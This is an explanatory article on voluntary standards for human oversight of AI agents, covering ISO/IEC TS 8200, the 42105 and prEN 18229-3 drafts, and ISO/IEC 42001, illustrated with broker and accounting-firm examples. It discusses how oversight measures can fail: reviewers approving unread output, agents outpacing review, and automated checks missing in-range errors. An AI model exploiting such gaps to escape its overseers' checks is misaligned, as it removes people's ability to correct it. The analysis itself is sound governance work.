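# Voluntary standards for human-AI co-agency and the oversight of AI-assisted work

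## Co-agency, voluntary standards and the vocabulary of oversight

Human-AI co-agency is work in which people and AI systems divide initiative, decisions, oversight and responsibility. It is a research term, but the practice is now common. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often through other software. It might draft a contract or issue a refund, with a person at least formally in charge. The law partly determines how much that person has to see and what they can stop. For the rest, organisations write their own rules or borrow them from voluntary standards, which are published sets of requirements or guidance that no law obliges them to follow.

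Outsiders easily misread the vocabulary of these standards. For instance, a certificate for AI management is evidence about a firm's procedures, but only weak evidence about any particular letter the firm's agent sends.

### The four dimensions of co-agency

This sense of the word follows *From Assistants to Agents*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Its author explains in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* that people tend to picture AI either as a tool, which stays outside questions of responsibility, or as an autonomous actor. The author found both pictures incomplete and wrote the article in response. An AI system at work does act, but within an arrangement that people have set up, so the article examines that arrangement along four dimensions: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution.

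An employee at an insurance broker might have an AI agent draft and send a letter to a client about a policy renewal.

Initiative belongs to whoever starts the process. The employee has it when she types the instruction, but it passes to the agent if the agent scans the renewals calendar overnight and starts the letter unprompted, even though the client might receive the same words.

Decision scope covers what kinds of decision the employee has handed over and how consequential they are. Choosing the premium to quote, or which clients get a discount, is more consequential than choosing the phrasing. An instruction like "write to the client about the renewal" doesn't specify which of these decisions she meant to hand over.

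Springer Nature Communities' *From Fear to Framework* describes oversight as a matter of who can monitor, review, intervene or revise. This is easy while a letter is still a draft in the outbox, but after it has been sent, correcting it means writing again to apologize.

Responsibility attribution concerns who remains answerable when an outcome is harmful or contested. Suppose the letter quotes £400 too little and the client accepts. Does the employee answer for it, or the manager who bought the agent, the broker as a firm, or the software's maker? The article argues that accountability should stay with institutions and not shift to the technical system, which here points to the broker. The broker must still decide who inside the firm deals with it.

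These four can vary independently. An agent might start every letter by itself but decide only the wording, with a person reading each one. Or an employee might start every letter by hand and never look at what went out. Ranking the two arrangements by the agent's autonomy would make the first look riskier, which seems wrong. The author similarly criticizes the vocabulary of autonomy, and adds that blurred roles and boundaries can erode human accountability even while all the humans are still there.

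The framework consists only of questions. It sets no limit on how large a discount an agent may offer, and the author describes the sector examples (schools, hospitals, government offices) as illustrations, not empirical findings. The term "co-agency" also has no settled meaning. Poudyal (2026), in *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency*, uses it for students and teachers working with generative AI and gives it three different dimensions: relational, regulatory and pedagogical. Poudyal says humans and AI share responsibility for educational outcomes, though people keep the primary responsibility. Both accounts make a human answerable for the result but share little else, so a reader needs to know which one a writer means.

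### No standard bears the name

As of December 2026, there is no recognised standard called "co-agency". Standards committees call related work "human-machine teaming". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write their AI standards jointly, have two projects under way under that heading.

The older project, ISO/IEC 25589, is a framework that, according to ISO/IEC, will supply concepts, definitions and design principles for describing how people and machines work together. The German standards institute (DIN) lists it as a committee draft in *ISO/IEC CD 25589*, so it is still some way from publication. ISO/IEC 25880 is closer to the broker's problem. ISO/IEC describe it as requirements and guidance for putting human-machine teaming into practice in organisations, for everyone who develops, produces or uses AI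 applications, which is more or less what the broker needs. But DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 25880* dates the start of the project to 17 June 2026, and so far there is only a working group's draft. Because both documents are still drafts, nobody can conform to either yet.

The published standard closest in name is on "transparent human and machine agency identification", approved by the IEEE, the engineers' professional association (IEEE, 2024). It concerns whether a person, a machine or some combination is behind a communication. It would bear on whether the broker's client can tell who wrote the letter, but not on who had to approve it. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025), from an American society for human factors research, proposes a method for testing AI systems together with the people who use them, particularly in high-risk applications.

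An organisation that wants rules for work shared between people and AI has to collect them from standards written for other purposes, because no single document sets them out.

### Who writes standards, and what makes them voluntary

In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that experts have agreed by consensus, that a recognised body has approved, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The rules add that a document does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, although a law or a contract that refers to it can. A firm may therefore have little choice about following a voluntary standard, for example if it is a small supplier whose largest customer writes the standard into the purchase contract.

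ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations in Geneva that work through national member bodies. IEEE also writes standards. In Europe the main bodies are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025) records that the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act. Government institutes also take part, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In February 2026 it opened an initiative on standards for AI agents, beginning with calls for comment on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do (NIST, 2026). Industry consortia write standards for narrower purposes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, for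 example, works on showing where a piece of media came from.

Individual companies also publish what they call standards. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Standard, which Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, classifies as internal governance. It would hardly count as a standard by ISO and IEC's definition, since Microsoft wrote it for itself and can change it at any time. Still, it is a published set of rules that no law imposes, and it may matter more to people who use Microsoft's products than any ISO or IEC standard does.

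Opinions differ on whether standards bodies should do so much of this work. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, argues in its paper that market-driven standards save governments from having to write technical rules and firms from having to meet different rules in every country. Schiff, whose chapter draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, is warier. He points out that legislators answer to the public, while the technical bodies they delegate to are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the industry they write standards for. The two views are compatible, since a process can be efficient for its participants and opaque to everyone else. Schiff's concern has some force for oversight, because the people harmed by badly supervised agents are usually clients or patients, who seldom sit on the committees that write the standards.

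### Requirements and guidance

The verb in a standard's provision shows how binding the provision is. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the committee thinks particularly suitable but the organisation may decline. "May" marks a permission. The rules reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law.

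If a standard has the clause "a person shall approve each letter before the agent sends it", a broker that skips the approval cannot claim to conform. It could if the clause used "should" instead of "shall". IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), which advises writers of safety standards on people and machines working together, uses the same two verbs to mark its own mandatory and optional parts.

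ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which their rules bar from containing requirements or recommendations. Schiff's examples of technical standards include one of these, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on testing the robustness of AI systems. Developers can learn from it, but they cannot truthfully advertise conformity with it because it has no requirements to meet.

ISO and IEC also allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. "Meaningful human oversight", a phrase the co-agency framework uses repeatedly, has the same defect. A committee that wants to require it has to replace it with things an auditor can check, such as a named approver, a log entry, or a stop function that works when tested. These are proxies, and a workplace can satisfy them without meaningful oversight. For example, a named approver can approve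 two hundred letters in a morning without reading any of them, and the log will still be complete.

### Four things a standard can govern

A standard can govern how an organisation runs its processes, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for managing AI, or it can govern a product, as AIUC-1 does for AI agents.

A voluntary standard can also govern a technical protocol, the agreed format in which programs exchange messages. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI developer Anthropic released in 2024. It gives AI applications a common way to make tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as send an email. Nemko Digital, a testing firm, calls it the practical standard for controlled interactions between agents. The protocol gained that status largely because so many developers built on it.

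Finally, a standard can govern a person's professional conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct addresses individual computing professionals and what they owe to the public. Some codes of conduct address organisations instead. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code, which the ICC describes, is for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The broker's letter involves all of these. Organisational process covers whether the firm has made anyone answerable for the agent. Product covers how the agent behaves when it reaches a limit, and protocol covers the form of its request to the email program. Professional conduct covers whether the employee reads a letter before it goes out under her name. A firm can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so the claim "we follow a recognised AI standard" is incomplete unless the firm says which of them the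 standard covers.

Standards also differ in whether they prescribe steps or results, which Schiff calls process-based and outcome-based standards. Steps are easier to verify, he argues, but encourage box-ticking. Prescribing results leaves organisations free to choose their own method, but results are harder to audit and easier to game. ISO and IEC prefer to prescribe results where possible. For a table, they would state the stability and strength it needs rather than demand four wooden legs. They also concede that performance requirements can involve complicated, costly and lengthy tests. For oversight, a process requirement might be that a reviewer approves every letter, and an outcome requirement might be that reviewers catch 95 of every 100 errors that a tester has planted. The outcome requirement is much closer to what the client cares about, but somebody has to pay to measure it.

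### Self-declaration, certification and accreditation

A self-declaration is an organisation's own statement that it or its product meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, treats the checks behind that statement as the organisation's own even if a hired consultant carries them out under its control.

Certification is a third party's written statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. The third party must be independent of whoever provides the thing being assessed and have no interest in using it.

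Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or auditor is competent to do its work. In January 2026, the UK's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the policy research centre CEPA.

ISO does not certify anyone, so "ISO certified" means that another body did the checking. It matters which body, because IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that accreditation is voluntary in most countries, and a certificate can come from a firm whose own competence nobody has examined. Even when a certificate is sound, the assurance it gives is not in itself a legal guarantee, according to the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

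### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor an AI system, understand its output, and override or stop it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve the AI's action before it takes effect. For example, an agent drafts a renewal letter, but the client doesn't receive it until an employee presses "send".

With a human on the loop, the AI acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The agent sends renewal letters, and the employee monitors them on a screen and can stop the run if the premiums look odd.

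The distinction applies to actions more than to whole systems. The same agent could wait for approval on any letter that quotes a price but send appointment reminders without it. It also matters whether an action can be undone, because watching is a weak substitute for approving when harm is immediate and permanent. An employee on the loop who spots a mistake in the tenth letter can correct the eleventh before it is sent, but the tenth client has already received theirs.

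Many writers use the terms more loosely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply "human in the loop" to someone who supervises a system's processes, which would cover both of the broker's arrangements. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that someone approves every action, or only that someone supervises the system. Mitchell and colleagues' larger complaint, that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, holds under either meaning. They argue that current agent designs give people almost none of the means they would need to check the work, and that long use of such systems erodes the skills needed for checking.

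## What ISO and European drafts mean by human oversight

An employee can oversee an AI agent only if the software lets her see what the agent is doing and interrupt it. ISO and IEC call this controllability and published a specification on it in 2024. Their document on human oversight is still a draft, and so is the European one.

### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is a technical specification intended mainly as guidance, although one clause sets requirements. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller (an authorised human or another external agent) to intervene in the system's functioning.

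The words "another external agent" mean that a controller can also be a program, such as a monitor that cuts off the insurance broker's agent after a hundred letters. ISO/IEC note that the human figure in one of their diagrams need not represent a human. A system can therefore be fully controllable with nobody watching it, which is why ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight and don't treat it as equivalent to oversight.

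The system must meet two conditions. It must be able to show the controller enough of its state to be controlled, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. If the broker's agent is working through 300 renewal letters, it has to show the employee something like its progress and the premiums it is quoting, and it has to pause when she presses "pause". If the button only freezes the display while letters keep going out, the system fails the second condition, even if the display is good.

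ISO/IEC uses the term "control point" for a place where a controller can act, such as a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. At the broker, the employee might be able to pause the run and edit a draft, while only the IT department can cut the agent off from the email system. The firm would then be able to stop the agent, but she would have only part of that ability.

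### What an operator needs in order to take over

In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points, which ISO/IEC call disengagement, and another takes them over, which they call engagement. The handover does not by itself change what the system does. If the employee takes over from a colleague at five past nine, the system keeps sending letters until she uses one of the controls she now has. Engagement can include a confirmation that control has passed to her. Without it, two colleagues can each believe that the other is in charge.

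An operator needs time as well as authority, a view of the system's state and the right control points. ISO/IEC recommend designing system states that last long enough for someone to test them or operate on them, that qualified people can observe, and that are reached through defined operations. If a letter passes from "draft" to "sent" in a fifth of a second, the draft state is of no use to a human reviewer.

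ISO/IEC would also like a transfer of control to stay within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity, and they warn of uncertainty on both sides while it happens. The employee may not know which letters have already gone out, and the agent may be halfway through one. The full specification costs 159 Swiss francs. The definitions and general concepts are free to read, but the free text gives only the headings of the detailed clauses on transfer, including the cost of a transfer, uncertainty during it and "collaborative control".

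### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones. This cautious rule is sensible for oversight. If nobody can tell what the agent is doing, the operator should treat its state as unsafe and not wait for evidence of harm.

One kind of unsafe state is "out of control", in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot execute them. The cause might be a lost connection, a defect, a resource shortage or a security problem. The definition doesn't require wild behaviour, so an agent that writes flawless letters after its link to the operator's console has failed counts as out of control.

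A system's safety is separate from whether it works as specified. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit evaluation system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. They count this as a failure but say it does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant might reasonably disagree, since losing a loan you qualify for is an unwanted consequence. The definition leaves open whose wishes count. This hardly matters for a machine press, since everyone agrees that crushing a hand is unwanted, but it matters a lot for decisions about people. Whoever writes the list of safe states will in effect decide whose wishes count.

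The list of states will also be incomplete. ISO/IEC concede that with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, nobody can determine all the possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. This is a major limitation for a scheme built on states, since testing every listed state doesn't test everything the agent might do. The scheme still has some use, because an operator can stop an agent without being able to name what it is doing.

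ISO/IEC consider control effective when it serves a specific purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span of control and works as intended. They say people can test this, and warn that some side effects are irreversible. A broker who tests the pause button should therefore check both whether the run stopped and what had already reached clients by then.

### ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, and still a draft

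ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, extends TS 8200 from controllers in general to people. Its scope statement equates human oversight with human control and monitoring of AI systems. On that wording, a person who only monitors a system is providing only part of the oversight. The document is for organisations of every type and applies throughout a system's life cycle, so it covers the broker's choice of an agent as well as the sending of the letters. This is a useful extension because someone else has usually decided which controls an employee will have before the employee starts using the system.

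ISO/IEC began the project in August 2023. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and ISO/IEC's German member took public comments until 16 February 2026. In June 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) catalogue entry for *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) still listed only the November draft, and no published edition appears to have followed by December. The entry can mislead because BSI labels this draft for comment "current" and gives it a publication date.

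The draft's title and scope both describe it as guidance, so it will not impose obligations once published, and a supplier's claim to conform to it would mean very little. It could still be useful as a checklist for a buyer or as a clause in a contract. Its quality as a checklist depends on the recommendations, which are in the paid text. The scope statement gives only their topics.

### What the European draft requires, and of whom

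The European committee on AI run by CEN and CENELEC is drafting a stricter standard, prEN 18229-3. It contains requirements as well as guidance, according to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*. The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under the EU's AI Act, these are mostly providers, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. The broker is a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, so most of the draft's requirements would fall on the company that sold the broker its agent.

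BSI issued the draft in Britain on 30 July 2026. DIN issued the same text in Germany as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. DIN sells the draft, but the table of contents is free, and this section's account of the clauses is based on its headings. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

The headings begin with risk. A provider identifies scenarios in which something could go wrong, works out how much time there is to react, then selects and documents oversight measures. This order seems right, since a daily check may be enough if a wrong premium does no damage until the client accepts it a week later, whereas an agent that moves money might leave the overseer a few seconds. The same part of the draft covers overload, conflict, periodic review of oversight assignments, and cases where real-time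 human intervention is technically infeasible.

DIN lists three categories of measure:

- continuous monitoring
- intervention triggered by an alert
- retrospective review

None of these titles mentions approval before the system acts, although one of them may still cover it. The only heading that plainly describes a required human review is in the clause on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Under that heading, the provider must use technical means to prevent unreviewed identifications. Further headings cover the reviewers' competence and independence.

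A person who oversees the system gets four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. With the broker's agent, the employee might disregard a premium that the agent suggests, or override it with her own figure. She might reverse a change that the agent has already made to a client's record, or use a safe state transition to halt the run without leaving any client with half a set of documents. Software can easily have one of these functions without the others, and many programs have a stop button but no way to undo.

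The draft also has a clause on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output, and one of its headings is testing for that bias. This test looks like the most demanding item on the list because, unlike checking a button, it requires the provider to have people use the system, presumably with some wrong outputs among the right ones, and see which errors they miss.

A provider cannot carry out every measure itself, so the draft sets conditions for leaving some to the deployer. One heading, "limitations on residual risk", suggests a cap on how much risk a provider may pass to the deployer. A cap would be valuable because without one, a provider could ship an agent with no safeguards and write in the manual that the deployer must supervise it at all times.

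### Why some sources still point to Part 1

*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article dated 18 February from the German electrical engineering association VDE, names EN 18229-1 as the coming standard that will turn the AI Act's oversight article into engineering measures. This was correct at the time. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, describes the earlier draft of EN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. Anyone looking for the European standard on oversight may now end up at the wrong document.

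The committee then split it up. By 11 March 2026 there was a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the end of May the committee had also moved transparency out of Part 3, and DIN dates the project on human oversight alone from 29 May. Part 1 now covers logging and Part 2 covers transparency. The documents are now closer to the European Commission's original request of May 2023, which listed record keeping, transparency and human oversight as separate subjects, according to The European Files.

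The material on oversight seems to have moved from Part 1 to Part 3 without changing much. VDE expected the old Part 1 to cover risk management, technical implementation, deployers' measures, biometric identification and instructions for use, and all of these are in the contents of Part 3. DIN's project page for Part 1 adds to the confusion by showing the new title, "Logging", above the old abstract about trustworthiness in general. A vendor that promises compliance with "EN 18229-1 on human oversight" is probably working from an old source, and a buyer should ask which text it means.

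All three parts are still under development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote if the result of the enquiry, or comment period, is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to Part 3, the text from the summer of 2026 may become the standard nearly unchanged, and anyone who objected to a clause would have to wait for the second edition. This matters more than it would for ISO/IEC 42105, because the EU can attach a presumption of legal conformity to a European standard of this kind.

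### Explanations, logs and audits

Explanation features, logs and audits can help an overseer, and firms sometimes offer them as proof of human oversight. But a firm could have all three and still have nobody who can stop the agent.

Explainability concerns why a system produced an output, which an overseer often doesn't need to know. ISO/IEC point out that controllability can be important precisely for systems whose outputs can't be fully explained. The employee can halt a run because the premiums look odd, even if she has no idea where they came from. Conversely, an agent might provide a clear explanation of each letter only after sending it, when she can no longer stop it. She still needs enough understanding to recognise an odd premium. The European draft accordingly includes support for interpreting outputs, which is a more modest aim than explaining the model.

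CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers logging in a separate draft, the May 2026 text of Part 1. It requires that an AI system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event can be an expected change that doesn't occur, so a log could in principle show that an approval was never given. The purposes of logging include identifying situations that may lead to risk, monitoring the product after its sale and helping deployers monitor it in operation.

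That last purpose overlaps with oversight. If the employee reads the log during the run and can pause the run, she can use the log to oversee it. The draft, however, describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it kept to its approved version and intended purpose. Where harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This is a reasonable rule for investigating harm that has already happened.

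Audit is harder to separate from oversight, because the European draft counts retrospective review as a form of oversight. The better test seems to be whether the reviewer can still change the outcome, rather than when the review happens. If the employee goes through yesterday's letters each morning and can withdraw a wrong quotation before the client relies on it, she is overseeing the agent. An auditor who samples the same letters in March and reports to the board may improve next year's letters but can't change these. Where oversight exists, auditors can also usefully examine it, for example by checking that the pause function works and that the person assigned to it still works there.

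### Three hard cases

A reviewer who sees every output but cannot reject any has a screen that meets ISO/IEC's condition about showing the system's state, but she isn't a controller because she has no control points. She also would not be overseeing the system under the scope of ISO/IEC 42105, since she monitors it without controlling it. The system may still be controllable if the IT department can stop it, and a supplier could truthfully say so.

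The answer depends partly on what the system does. If it only recommends premiums and she writes the letters, she can disregard a bad recommendation without any special function. If it sends the letters itself, ignoring an output has no effect. In a third case, the software has a "reject" button, but her manager has told her not to use it. TS 8200 handles this case well because it requires a controller to be authorised, so having the button without permission to use it does not make her a controller.

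Under the definitions in TS 8200, a system with a stop button that nobody knows how to use is still controllable, because the button is a control point and the system would obey it. But controllability is only a prerequisite for control, which also needs a person who can perform it. The European draft goes further and includes a heading on training material for the people whom the deployer designates. If the broker never opens that material, the provider might still fully meet the standard while the broker has no working oversight, because a standard for providers can't require a customer's staff to take training. VDE notes that the AI Act requires the deployer to designate competent and trained people.

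Some agents act faster than anyone can read. If an agent sends 600 letters a minute and a careful reader needs a minute for each, one minute of operation produces ten hours of reading. Adding more reviewers or giving them a better screen won't fix this.

TS 8200 is easier to satisfy because it allows the controller to be a program. Software could check each premium against a permitted range and stop the run when one falls outside it. That is control, and probably good practice, but it is human oversight only to the extent that a person set the range, gets the alert and can act on it. If the agent quotes a wrong premium that is within the range, the check won't prompt anyone to review the letter.

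The heading in prEN 18229-3 on infeasible real-time intervention shows that its committee anticipated this problem. The clause itself would determine which measures are acceptable instead, but the draft's other categories suggest alerts and retrospective review. Both work tolerably when an action is reversible. The employee can restore 600 changed calendar entries after lunch and nobody is worse off. But if the agent sends 600 letters that each quote a price, clients will have begun to reply before the review starts. The broker could make the agent wait for approval before sending them, but would lose most of the speed it bought the agent for.

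## Organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The firm's management decides whether the broker's agent should wait for approval. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, covers how an organisation makes, records and revisits such decisions. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it, including a small accounting firm whose staff draft reports with a chatbot they did not build.

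The original edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text for India, and a European edition appeared in 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

### From scope to correction

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers, and writes this scope down. It could include the chatbot in its tax department and leave out the one in payroll. "Top management" means whoever runs the part of the organisation inside the scope, who may be a department head. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read the scope first.

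Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Top management also assigns responsibilities, but Clause 5.3 specifies only two, which are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on its performance. The clause otherwise refers to "relevant roles", and the organisation decides which roles are relevant. The clause does not require the organisation to assign a person to approve an AI system's output.

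The organisation next assesses risk using its own criteria for what is acceptable, whereas EU law lists certain uses as high-risk. It identifies risks and estimates their consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, then compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks. A separate impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people inside and outside the organisation. For a chatbot, one highly foreseeable misuse is an employee pasting an answer into a report without reading it.

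The organisation then decides which controls it needs. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. The organisation compares its list with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. It records the controls it applies, and its reasons for leaving others out, in a Statement of Applicability. A designated manager must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

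Once the controls are running, clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether they work and to consider corrective action if they don't. The organisation must also repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change. A supplier replacing the model behind a chatbot would presumably count, though the standard doesn't settle this.

Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the organisation meets both ISO/IEC 42001 and its own rules. The organisation has to choose auditors who can be impartial, so an accountant who approves reports shouldn't audit those approvals. Top management reviews the audit results. Outside certification is separate, and the bodies that do it have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006.

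Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers failures to meet a requirement, which the standard calls nonconformities. The organisation corrects the failure and deals with its consequences, looks for the cause and for similar cases, then checks whether the remedy worked. It keeps a record of each nonconformity and its response.

### Whether Annexes A and B are binding

Secondary sources disagree on whether organisations must implement every Annex A control in ISO/IEC 42001. EY writes that organisations will need to comply with 38 controls during assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* states that not all Annex A controls are mandatory. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* labels Annexes A and B "normative", which is correct but easily misread as "compulsory".

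The standard's own text supports the Cloud Security Alliance. Under the first clause of Annex A, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation need not use all the listed controls and may design its own. The contents page marks both annexes as normative, which in ISO and IEC usage means that they are part of the standard's provisions and not background reading, but provisions can be recommendations as well as requirements.

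Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to compare its controls with those in Annex A, consider the relevant ones, and justify both what it includes and what it excludes. It can exclude a control because, for example, the risk assessment found it unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement the operational controls it has determined are necessary. A firm that writes "every report has a named reviewer" into its Statement of Applicability must therefore name a reviewer for every report, which was previously optional.

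Annex B repeats the controls with "should" in place of "shall" (one control on data preparation keeps its "shall", apparently by mistake) and adds guidance on carrying them out. An organisation must consider this guidance, but may modify it or use its own method instead, and it need not explain in the Statement of Applicability which parts it did not follow.

### Where people appear in the standard

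The phrase "human oversight" does not appear in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 or in its 38 controls, whereas clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. Standards Australia lists human oversight among the Annex A controls, but the explicit references are in the Annex B guidance.

Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on competence, is the requirement that most directly affects people working with AI. The organisation must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of it. This clearly covers someone who reviews a chatbot's drafts. Clause 7.3 also requires people to know the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system, and the consequences of not conforming to it.

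Several reference controls also concern people. A.3.2 covers the allocation of roles, A.4.6 the documentation of staff and their competences, and A.10.2 the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. Under A.3.3 the organisation sets up a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends allowing anonymous reports and protecting people from reprisals. An employee could use this process to report that her manager has told her never to reject an output.

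An organisation that adopts the three brief controls on use documents its processes (A.9.2) and objectives (A.9.3) for responsible use, and makes sure that people keep to the system's documented intended uses (A.9.4). An employer could satisfy the wording of all three without naming anyone who can stop the system.

Most of the detail on oversight is in the guidance to A.9.3. It recommends deciding at which stages of a system's life to include meaningful human oversight, and suggests having reviewers check outputs, with authority to override the system's decisions. It also suggests considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. Overseers should be trained and understand the system's instructions and their own duties. Other parts of Annex B recommend telling users how and when to override a system, and recording in the impact assessment which oversight tools are available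 to avoid harm.

This is sensible advice, and an organisation that followed all of it would probably oversee its AI well, but none of it is required.

### An accounting firm's Statement of Applicability

Suppose an accounting firm has thirty staff who draft management reports for clients with a chatbot bought from a supplier. Clients sometimes show these reports to their banks. In its risk assessment, the firm finds that the most serious risk is that a bank will lend on the basis of a wrong profit figure that nobody noticed. It also worries about client data going to the supplier.

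Part of its Statement of Applicability might look like this. The last column shows what the firm could keep as evidence and isn't part of the statement.

| Control | Decision | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities (A.3.2) | Include | Each report needs one accountant who answers for it | List of roles, reviewer's name on each report |
| Human resources (A.4.6) | Include | Reviewers must be able to recognise a wrong figure | Qualifications, training records |
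| Impact on individuals (A.5.4) | Include | Clients rely on the reports | Dated impact assessment |
| Development processes (A.6.1.3) | Exclude | The firm develops no AI | Supplier contract |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Include | The firm must be able to trace what the chatbot drafted | Chat history in the client's file |
| Data for development (A.7.2) | Exclude | The firm trains no models | Supplier contract |
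| Processes for responsible use (A.9.2) | Include | Staff must know what they may use the chatbot for | Written procedure, approval records |
| Objectives for responsible use (A.9.3) | Include | Unchecked figures are the largest risk | Written objective, monthly count of errors |
| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Include | The supplier handles client data and can change the model | Supplier review, notices of changes |
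| Second reading of reports meant for banks (the firm's own control) | Include | A bank may lend on a wrong figure | Second reader's checklist |

The firm cannot opt out of duties that come from the clauses. It must assign responsibilities, ensure and document that its reviewers are competent, assess the chatbot's impact, monitor its controls, run internal audits and correct failures. If it excluded the control on impact on individuals, clause 6.1.4 would still require it to assess that impact.

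A firm that only uses AI can reasonably exclude the development controls, but excluding A.6.1.3 also removes some of the guidance on human oversight, including the advice to specify the processes and tools for oversight. A.9.3 then matters more for that firm.

The firm has to give a reason if it excludes control A.9.3. But it can include the control, choose privacy and fairness as its objectives, and ignore the suggestion about human reviewers without explaining the omission in its Statement of Applicability. This may leave the client worse off than if the firm had excluded the control and justified it.

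The standard also lets the firm decide how much to check, whether that is every report or one in ten. Checking one in ten can conform if the firm has assessed the risk, found it acceptable under its own criteria, and had a designated manager accept the remaining risk. A law, a professional rule or a client's contract may require more, and the firm's policy must include a commitment to meet such requirements where they apply. Clients are not guaranteed access to the list of controls the firm chose, because the firm must make it available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

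Suppose the firm sends out a report that overstates profit by £40,000 because the reviewer skipped the check against the ledger. The firm has broken its own procedure, so clause 10.2 applies. The firm would send a corrected report, warn the client in case the bank has seen the old one, look through that reviewer's other reports, and find out why the reviewer skipped the check. If the cause was a deadline that left four minutes per report, retraining the reviewer won't help.

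If the reviewer made the check but missed the error, it is less clear that there is a nonconformity, since nobody broke a rule. Clause 8.1 still applies because a control has failed to produce its intended result, but under that clause the firm only has to *consider* corrective action.

### What the NIST framework adds

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the other common starting point. It has no certification, and it sets out four functions that an organisation repeats: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). NIST published the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI with more than two hundred suggested actions.

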